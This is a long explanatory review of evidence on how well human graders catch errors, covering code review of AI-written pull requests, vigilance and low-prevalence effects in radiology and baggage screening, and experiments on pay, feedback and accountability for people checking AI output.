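These later checks don't measure how many more errors the original reviewers would have caught with an hour per question, because the later checkers had other advantages besides time. They compared several experts' opinions, and FutureHouse and Zhai and colleagues both used AI. They also had reason to expect errors, whereas the original reviewers were told to focus on whether a question suited the benchmark.

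### When longer reading adds little

Extra time improves discrimination only if graders know enough to use it. Clinicians in the study by Recchia and colleagues spent about half an hour on each question and still often agreed with GPT-4's wrong answers. The reply from Phan and colleagues suggests one reason time may not be enough. A reviewer who has never heard of the decades-old paper that settles a question may not find it in an hour, while a colleague who has read it can answer at once.

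Sometimes the text gives the reader too little information. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can follow the reasoning that an AI model writes out before its answer. Eighty people with university degrees read text that two models had produced while solving simple arithmetic problems. Each of the 50 questions highlighted a target sentence and four earlier ones. Participants had to choose which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the target sentence.

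Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have produced 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People with a STEM background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI more often. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, but time spent was unrelated to whether they answered correctly.

Because the participants chose their own times, this last result could hide a benefit. If they spent longer on the harder questions, the extra time might have helped just enough to cancel out the greater difficulty. But an example from the test suggests that thinking for longer would have helped little. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the highlighted sentence gave the length of each sprint. An ordinary reader would expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. It actually depended on the stock phrase "Hmm,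 let me break this down step by step," and reading for longer would not reveal that.

Qwen-3's text was harder to follow than DeepSeek-R1's. Participants answered 38% of the questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, which is below the rate for guessing.

Levy and colleagues did not ask participants to find errors, and the models had solved all the arithmetic problems correctly. A grader can work out how far the man runs without knowing which sentence influenced which. The result matters more to someone who reads the text to learn how the model reached its answer than to a grader, who needs to know whether each step is justified.

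### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Employers seldom tell checkers how long to spend on each item, but they can cut that time by assigning more items. Software companies keep unusually detailed records of this. Developers submit proposed changes to a program as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on before the changes become part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later the company was close to that goal and labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

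Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests. The added pull requests were also larger, so the lines to review probably more than doubled. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week and receives 20 pull requests of 200 lines each. The reviewer has 15 minutes for each and must read 800 lines an hour. With 40 pull requests of 260 lines, the reviewer has seven and a half minutes for each and must read about 2,100 lines an hour. Real reviewers may have worked longer hours to keep up, so the doubled load does not prove that they spent half as long on each pull request.

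Other evidence suggests that people did review less closely. Within months of the new goal, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than human reviewers did, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without any comment. A careful reviewer may have no comments on a good change, but it is less likely that changes suddenly improved enough to explain the drop in comments.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. It would be easy to conclude that the reviewers were still catching errors as well as before. But a reversal happens only if a change contains an error, the reviewer misses it, and someone later discovers it and decides to undo the change:

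reversal rate = share of changes with an error × share of those errors missed × share of misses later found and reversed

Suppose that 10% of changes contained a serious error before review and reviewers caught 60% of the errors. Errors would remain in 4% of changes. If better AI tools then halved the share of changes with an error to 5%, but rushed reviewers caught only 20% of the errors, errors would still remain in 4% of changes. If developers later found and reversed half of these changes, the reversal rate would be 2% in both periods, even though the catch rate had dropped by two-thirds. Automated reviewers could also hide a drop in human reviewers' catch rate by catching errors that people now miss.

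The records may also have ended too soon to show some errors. The share of pull requests written by AI rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended. Some errors appear only when a program has many more users or when another developer changes the surrounding code. Even if the rate of reversals stays constant, a company that merges twice as many changes will have about twice as many reversals.

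The flat rates are still some evidence against a serious decline in quality. If human review had been the main protection against obvious failures, a large drop in attention should have led to more reversals or fixes within a few months. Perhaps reviewers had caught few such failures. Code review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and a company could lose that benefit long before the loss affected the reversal rate.

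### What review records can and can't measure

Records from other organisations also suggest that people review AI-written code less often, although the result depends on how researchers weight the data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share barely changed over the period. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people rather than a general tendency to review AI code less often.

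Human review was rarest for the contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators". Fewer than 30% of their pull requests received one, or about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of the difference reflects who these contributors were and how they already worked.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. If the people who know the code least also receive the least checking, familiarity with the code does not protect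 against errors during either writing or review.

By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found signs of closer attention. Pull requests from all five AI agents it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five received more comments. The faster merging may simply mean people gave the agents smaller and better-defined tasks. The time before a merge also includes hours when nobody is reading the pull request.

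More comments per pull request do not necessarily mean closer reading either. *Comprehension Audits* found that human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen, and both results could be true if pull requests had become longer. Bots can also inflate the comment count. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

A company could measure the effect of workload more directly by planting errors in a small share of changes and randomly varying how many changes each reviewer receives. It would remove any planted errors that reviewers missed before the code reached customers. Comparing the catch rate in light and heavy weeks would then show how many more errors reviewers miss when they have less time per change, which can't be learned from the reversal rate or the number of comments.

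## Long sessions, fatigue and rare errors

Reviewers with more changes to check may also work longer without a rest. The catch rate can fall during a long session because people tire or lose concentration, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. When errors are rare, even reviewers who have just started work can miss a larger share of them, because people who seldom see an error are less ready to report one. This second effect, called the prevalence effect, is easy to confuse with the first because people who look for rare things, such as airport screeners and radiologists, often do so for hours at a time.

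### Laboratory origins of the two effects

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*.

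A drop like this can come from lower discrimination (d′), a stricter criterion or both. Vigilance research has linked declines in d′ to tasks in which signals come quickly and observers must compare each one with a remembered standard. In other tasks, observers may only have become more reluctant to report what they see.

In the best-known experiment on prevalence, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People in such searches can look at each image for as long as they like, whereas Mackworth's observers could miss a signal by glancing away.

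The prevalence effect is mainly a change in the criterion. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, summarise experiments in which d′ stayed the same while people became much less willing to say a target was present. People also gave up searching sooner. In principle, this could also lower d′, because people can't detect a target they never look at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead attributes the misses to people's attention lapsing more often when targets are rare. If so, the prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may have a common cause.

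### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether rarity also affects experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last cases were inserted, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a test session of about three hours.

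The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the test, though this difference was not statistically significant. All six test readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The missed cancers were therefore visible to people with the same training.

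These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test, so the criterion may not be the only thing that changed. If d′ had stayed at 1.4 and the radiologists had only become more willing to flag scans, they would still have missed about 23% of the cancers in the test. More thorough searching could explain the rest of the improvement, but so could chance, since the clinic result depends on a single reading of each of 50 cancers.

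The two settings differed in stakes as well as prevalence. In the test, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a wrong decision. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. But a false alarm in the test had no consequences, and that may have made the radiologists more willing to flag cases. Removing this difference would have required adding many cancer cases to a real clinic's workload or asking radiologists to read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory.

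### Reading X-rays after a day's work

Fatigue at the end of a working day seems to make it harder to tell abnormal cases from normal ones. Krupinski and colleagues asked 20 radiologists and 20 residents to look for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before a day of clinical work and once after it. *Fatigue in radiology* reports that the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on how readily readers report a fracture, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This means that if the average reader saw one X-ray with a fracture and one without, they would find the fractured one more suspicious 88.5% of the time before work and 85.2% after.

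In the simplest signal detection model, that is a drop in d′ from about 1.7 to 1.5. A reader with the cutoff midway between the two curves would miss about 23% of fractures instead of 20%. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes eye-tracking on some of the images, in which tired readers took longer to first look at a fracture, whether or not they reported it. The same group confirmed the drop in accuracy in a second experiment with 44 readers and CT scans.

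*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the loss was greater among residents than among fully qualified radiologists. This is some evidence that experience protects against fatigue, although the review also mentions conflicting results from the 1970s and 1980s. Half of the bone cases contained a fracture, so the experiment can't show how tired readers perform when abnormalities are rare.

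### A million mammograms in two orders

In the English breast-screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and if they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Readers work through the images in batches. If both go through a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they will both be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether it would help to have one reader go through the batch in reverse order.

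The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 qualified readers at 46 screening centres. For each batch, typically of about 35 women, software randomly chose whether the two readers would review the cases in the same order or in opposite orders.

| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Disagreements between readers | 3.43% | 3.48% |

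None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for cancer detection ran from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women to four more. Earlier records had suggested that the remedy could raise detection by five per 10,000, and the researchers designed the trial to detect an increase of that size. The interval excludes an increase that large, which is good evidence that the remedy doesn't achieve it.

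About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as the researchers intended. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit. But the 16 centres that concealed the first decision had the same result.

The remedy could not help much because an individual reader's cancer detection rate hardly changed over the course of 40 cases. The share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. These were exploratory analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance.

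In the 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalyzed the data with three years of follow-up, which revealed cancers that screening had missed. They also combined batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes, so they could track performance over as many as 200 women.

| Women examined since last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
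| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As a session went on, readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but detected about the same share of cancers. Measured d′ did not change, while the criterion for recall became stricter. The pattern was the same whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so it can't be due to more suspicious cases coming first. It also appeared within sessions of the same length, so it can't be due to faster readers choosing longer sessions.

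Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with time on the task. Overall accuracy did improve because fewer healthy women had unnecessary tests, but a reader whose criterion becomes stricter while d′ stays the same should also miss more cancers. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 4% of healthy women. If a stricter criterion reduces wrong recalls to 2.5%, the simplest signal detection model predicts that the reader will catch about 74% of cancers, 8% fewer than before.

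The data do not exclude a loss of that size. The researchers estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women examined (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that estimate compounds to a drop of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% drop to a 3% rise. The evidence that detection does not decline is therefore much stronger for a batch of 40 than for a session of 200.

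Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists that did find a small drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases in a session, the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women fell by 0.2 and the number of healthy women recalled fell by ten, or 50 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed. The study was observational, and the radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later.

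Recall sometimes rises as people read for longer. The Hospitalist describes a study in which the odds of a false alarm rose by 9% per hour when less experienced radiologists read ordinary digital mammograms, and by 12.1% per hour when they read three-dimensional ones. The odds hardly changed among more experienced radiologists. The researchers suggested that the junior readers compensated for fatigue by recalling more women. Some tired graders may therefore object more often and others less, and averaging the two groups could hide both changes.

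The drifting criterion also meant that, in the English data, two women with identical mammograms would have had different chances of recall if one mammogram was read first in a session and the other last. If an essay marker drifted in the same way, the first students would be treated more harshly than the last. Having a second marker read the essays in reverse order would spread this unfairness more evenly, but the screening trial gives no reason to expect that it would catch more errors.

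### Why the screening results are weaker than the laboratory ones

The sessions were long enough for vigilance to decline. A batch of 40 mammograms takes 20 to 30 minutes, and in laboratory tasks most of the decline occurs within the first 25 to 35 minutes. Many sessions in the later analysis lasted more than two hours.

The type of task probably matters more. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so a reader whose mind wanders can look again. Readers also set their own pace and can rest when they need to. They know that a missed cancer could harm someone, whereas Mackworth's observers watched for a meaningless jump of a clock hand. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite Hancock, who argues that the conditions of vigilance experiments create the whole effect.

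Letting people set their own pace may not help once the workload is heavy. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace, performance showed little sign of declining at low or medium workloads, but it did decline when bags came quickly. Software reviewers whose workload has doubled may face the same problem.

A low threshold for recall may also have protected the English readers. If readers begin a session by recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer, the women they stop recalling when they become slightly stricter are mostly healthy. A grader who already objects only to blatant errors would miss more real errors after the same shift.

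Like a radiologist reading mammograms, a grader checking an AI's proof or report keeps the material in view and can usually set the pace. This makes a classic vigilance decrement less likely, but it does not prevent the prevalence effect. Many graders also lack a radiologist's strong reason to keep looking.

### Rarer errors from better AI

The signal detection model predicts that as AI systems improve and errors become rarer, a grader's catch rate can fall without any loss of skill. The miss rates from the 2005 baggage experiment illustrate the possible effect on 1,000 AI answers.

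| Answers that are wrong | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

Better AI still makes the accepted answers safer, but the number of errors that get through falls by less than the number the AI makes. In this example, the AI makes 50 times fewer errors, but the catch rate drops from 93% to 70%, so the number that get through falls by a factor of 12.

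That benefit disappears if people respond to better AI by asking it for much more work. With 12 times as many answers to check, about as many errors would get through as before. In a similar example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

An experiment could test the prediction by mixing the same 50 wrong AI answers with 50 correct ones for some graders and with 950 for others. If the second group caught fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms per correct answer, but had the same d′, rarity would have changed their criterion without reducing their skill. The graders would need to learn the error rate from the answers, since that is how people learn to trust an AI system at work.

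Experiments with blood cell images come fairly close to this design. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who had learned to recognise cancerous cells in microscope images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed them less often but raised more false alarms.

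At 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells than a single student did. A majority vote helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If seven independent graders each miss 40% of errors, their majority misses about 29%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 71%. A panel voting on rare AI errors could therefore agree unanimously on a wrong verdict more often than its size suggests. Sending an answer for further checks whenever one grader objects would avoid this, but it would also produce more false alarms.

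### Known errors, feedback and breaks

One remedy is to mix in items with known errors, so that graders see errors more often. Many countries require a similar practice at airports. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells screeners when they have found one. The main aims are training and monitoring, but the extra targets may also help screeners find real weapons.

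In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Students found a larger share of these Ts when 50 displays with feedback were added, whether in one block or scattered throughout. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the extra targets worked by making people expect more targets, and that feedback alone did not produce the benefit. The extra targets mainly helped people find targets that looked like the planted ones. This supports the concern that graders who learn to catch planted errors may still miss the errors an AI actually makes.

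Epping and colleagues tried a similar remedy with 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform. A fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. They mixed in cells with known answers, which gave participants feedback and determined who won prize money. When a fifth of the known cells were cancerous too, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous unlabelled cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the known cells were cancerous, misses fell but false alarms rose.

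The effects on false alarms probably differ because the tasks differ. A T is unmistakable once a person looks at it, so searching harder finds more targets without adding false alarms. A cell can look ambiguous even after close inspection, so a person who catches more cancerous cells by being more suspicious will also flag more healthy ones. Some errors in AI answers, such as a wrong date, are like the T, and others, such as a doubtful step in a proof, are more like the cell.

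Epping and colleagues got a better result by asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, because their doubts contained useful information that a yes-or-no answer discards. They used the known cells to work out how far people underestimated, corrected each person's estimates, and then corrected the average of nine people's estimates. With a fifth of the known cells cancerous, this reduced the group's miss rate to about 9%, compared with 28% for a majority vote on yes-or-no answers. The false alarm rate was about 3%.

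Inserting known errors also gives graders more to check. Raising the share of wrong answers from 1% to 10% in a batch of 1,000 would require adding 100 wrong answers, or about 10% more reading. Some of that time might be better spent on a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not catch more cancers than having two people screen each image.

Even false feedback can shift the criterion. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than those without feedback, with no significant change in d′. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. In a second experiment, false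 feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses.

Forcing people to slow down has been less successful. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including a delay before people could answer and an eye-tracker that showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

Breaks make people feel less tired, but the evidence that they improve detection is weak. In *Take a break*, radiologists who had a break during a two-hour session of reading three-dimensional mammograms reported less fatigue, with no significant change in accuracy. *Take a break* cautions that the radiologists were experienced and that the number of cases may have mattered. In the English screening data, a break partly reset the criterion, making readers more willing to recall women, but d′ was no higher. Readers recalled about 5%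 of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, compared with 3.2% after 200 women without a break.

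## Experiments that pay or hold checkers to account

Graders may stop checking too early because they gain nothing by continuing. Employers could pay them for good checking or hold them accountable for their verdicts. To test whether either works, researchers have to assign the incentive at random, because careful people may otherwise choose the jobs that reward care.

### Longer work and the same mistakes

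Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that offered people nothing, a little or a lot for performing well. The most common result was no effect on average performance, but pay often helped with judgment tasks in which trying harder leads to better answers. They describe performance as depending on both effort and "cognitive capital", roughly what people already know how to do, so extra effort may achieve little if the knowledge is missing. They also note that no replicated study had made violations of rationality disappear just by raising pay.

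Most such experiments offered small sums, so people might still answer correctly when a lot of money is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student first answered one kind of question without pay. For a second kind, the researchers randomly offered a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

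The questions were puzzles that many people get wrong. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Students had to give the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. The answer is about 7.8%, but people usually guess too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. A grader faces the same calculation when an automatic checker flags an answer from an AI system that is seldom wrong.

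Students who could earn $130 took about 40% longer than those who could earn $1.30, but their error rates did not differ significantly on five of the six types of task. The results rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even with the $130 bonus, students got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong. A group of 68 economists and students of experimental economics had predicted much larger gains, expecting performance to rise by 25% with the $1.30 bonus and by another 25% with the $130 bonus.

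The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The large bonus raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small gain. Of the six tasks, this one is probably closest to grading a plausible error that the grader knows enough to catch, because people who doubt their first answer can usually work out the right one.

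Experts might respond to pay more than these students did, because they have more knowledge to apply when they try harder. In a memory experiment using accounting material, performance-based pay improved results more for participants who knew more accounting. But remembering accounts is very different from finding errors in them.

### Paying for more work or better work

In 2009, Mason and Watts varied how much they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for small sums. The payment for each task did not depend on quality. Workers on higher pay did more tasks but did them no better. They also considered their work more valuable, so they were no more motivated than workers on lower pay.

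The structure of the pay mattered more than the amount. A quota, which pays workers for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each unit. An employer who pays graders per answer should therefore not expect a higher fee to make them read more closely, since it may just encourage them to grade more answers.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, offered Mechanical Turk workers a bonus for high-quality work. They found that the bonus improved quality in some tasks, and that in those tasks the exact standard for earning it was not very important. The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether workers got better at telling errors from correct work or only changed how readily they flagged errors.

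### Rewards for finding rare targets

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and rewarding each catch might offset this. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked people to look for a familiar object in a cluttered scene. They varied how often the object appeared, the reward for detecting it and the penalty for missing it. Detection fell when the object was rare, but larger rewards restored it. A model in which people maximise their expected reward accurately predicted detection in every condition.

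This conflicts with the experiments cited by Lynn and colleagues, in which people did not easily adapt their cutoff to the payoffs. Koch and Perona argue that earlier studies misjudged how people perceive rewards. If $10 feels only five times as good as $1 to someone, a researcher who calculates in dollars will think that person responds too little to the payoffs.

The detection rate may have recovered because people searched for longer or became readier to say that the target was there, even if they were no better at telling targets from other objects. If graders of AI work become readier to report errors, they could wrongly flag many correct answers. Suppose a grader with a d′ of 1.5 reads 1,000 answers, of which ten are wrong. In the signal detection model, a catch would have to pay 99 times as much as a correct acceptance to move the grader's cutoff to the midpoint between the distributions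 for correct and wrong answers. The grader would then catch about eight of the ten errors but wrongly flag about 224 correct answers.

Longer searching would probably add fewer false alarms if the errors were as unmistakable as the letter T in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Koch and Perona's participants quickly learned the best strategy, but this may be harder for graders because they often don't find out whether the answers they accepted were right.

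### Bonuses for checking an AI's answers

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, paid 114 people to solve difficult mazes with an AI's help. The AI suggested an exit, and for half the participants it also highlighted a path to it. Each participant could earn one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

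People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was lower. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this is in log odds, a common unit for yes-or-no outcomes, someone who accepted half of the wrong answers at the lower bonus would accept about 28% at 50 cents.

This measure counts only mazes on which the AI was wrong, so it leaves out false alarms. But people could not have earned much just by distrusting the AI, because they still had to find the right exit. The higher bonus probably made more people trace the maze themselves. Tracing a maze takes effort but no special knowledge, so pay should help with this kind of task. People also worked under both rates in one session, which may have made the higher one seem more attractive than it would in a job that always paid 50 cents.

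Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance more than the fifty-fold increase in the bonus (estimates of 2.47 and 0.93). In another experiment in the series, 15 people saw the path turn blue where the AI had gone through a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. An employer may therefore gain more by making errors easy to check than by paying people to do difficult checks. But a program can easily detect a path that crosses a wall, and if software could mark plausible errors as reliably, graders would have little to do.

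In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit from a bonus in a task closer to grading. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten figures, each beside the table it came from. The researchers scored the verdicts on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. Everyone earned £1.95, and a randomly chosen half learned that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75.

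The bonus made people slightly more likely to reject figures, including correct ones, but the effect was too small to matter, and accuracy did not improve. Because Beck and colleagues measured misses and false alarms separately, their results suggest that the bonus had little effect on either people's ability to tell correct figures from incorrect ones or their threshold for rejecting a figure.

The incentive was weak, however. The average participant could expect 7.5 pence from it, or less than a penny per figure, and one more right verdict only slightly improved the chance of finishing in the top 10%. By contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 50 cents for every correct maze. Beck and colleagues also suggest that workers may already have been doing their best and that the difficulty of the task held them back. The errors people caught give this explanation some support.

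| Error in the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented figure, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that did not meet the reporting rules | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand the rules, which the researchers explained beforehand and repeated on every screen. In another case the AI's figure was correct, but participants had to know about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly. A larger bonus might have led people to compare figures more carefully, but in this case it would have helped those who didn't know the two methods only if it led them to look them up.

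People's attitudes to AI predicted their results better than the bonus did. Sceptics missed fewer errors, raised more false alarms and were more accurate overall. Their advantage may depend on how common the errors were. With four of seven figures wrong, someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, while participants averaged about two-thirds. In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the AI was right 80% of the time, the more sceptical group was less accurate.

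### Having to correct what one flags

Beck and colleagues also varied what participants had to do after rejecting a figure. Some only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value. Those who had to enter a value missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they needed stronger evidence to reject a figure.

This did not make them less accurate overall. They judged 68% of figures correctly, compared with 66% among those who only had to flag errors, although the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The small gain means false alarms fell by more than misses rose. For example, if the catch rate fell by three percentage points, the false alarm rate must have fallen by almost nine points to raise accuracy by two.

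Beck and colleagues attribute the change to people avoiding extra work. Some participants may also have found, while looking for the right value, that the AI's figure was correct. That could explain part of the drop in false alarms, but not the additional misses.

The extra work in this experiment was typing one number, but repairing an AI's proof or report can take much longer. Suppose a grader earns $10 per answer and takes 20 minutes to read each one. A grader who accepts every answer earns $30 an hour. If the grader has to spend another 40 minutes correcting each answer they flag, they earn only $10 an hour on flagged answers. The grader then has a financial reason to let doubtful answers through, even though the employer required corrections to get better work.

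Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the answers and another correct those the first group flags. The second group would need time to reread the flagged answers, but the first would lose nothing by flagging them. An employer could also ask the first group to say where each error is, which takes less work than a full correction.

### Making people answer for their checking

An employer can also hold graders to account without paying them more, for instance by telling them that someone will review their verdicts. In *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment on the errors that this would have to prevent. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that alerted them when an event needed a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

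On six occasions the aid failed to mention an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these recommendations. They underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overall, the aid raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

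Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. This suggests that accountability can help when it covers the quality of decisions. A manager who only asks graders how many answers they have finished isn't holding them accountable for quality.

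*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 undergraduates who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but not if they were accountable for their performance. Errors in such a task can include both firing on friendly forces and failing to identify enemies, so a drop in total errors could mean either that students got better at telling the two apart or that they became more or less ready to call a target an enemy.

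More recently, Le and Kunz ran six experiments on the work that employees accept from AI, with a total of 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees from several industries in one experiment. They attribute people's intentional neglect to check AI-generated output, even when it contains systematic errors, to a lack of accountability for monitoring. If the neglect is intentional, accountability could help considerably, because people who skip a check on purpose may be able to do it well. It should help less when a grader reads closely but still misses the error.

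Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough to make them check more carefully. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, people told about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those told about their own responsibility did not. The reminder may have had little effect because nobody was going to question the participants' choices.

How a supervisor reviews verdicts also affects which mistakes graders worry about. If the supervisor hears only about missed errors, graders can protect themselves by flagging anything doubtful. If the supervisor checks a random sample of all verdicts, false alarms can embarrass graders too, so they have more reason to find out whether each answer is right.

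### Testing a bounty on specialists

None of these experiments paid qualified specialists for each error they found in AI work. Most participants were students or online workers, and Beck and colleagues call for similar experiments with domain experts. Without such experiments, it is unclear whether paying mathematicians or physicians per error would make them check more carefully or only object more often.

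To test whether incentives help graders catch plausible AI errors, researchers could ask specialists to grade AI answers in their own field and randly assign each of them one of three contracts. The first would pay a flat fee, the second would add a bounty for each confirmed error, and the third would also deduct money for false reports. The errors should be ones that AI systems made without being asked to and that other specialists have already confirmed. Each grader would rate how suspicious an answer seemed and say where the error was, and the researchers would record how long the grader spent on it.

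If the bounty raised both d′ and reading time, that would suggest specialists were checking more thoroughly. Including some answers from a neighbouring field would show how much the improvement depends on knowledge, because the bounty should help less with those answers even if the specialists work just as hard on them.

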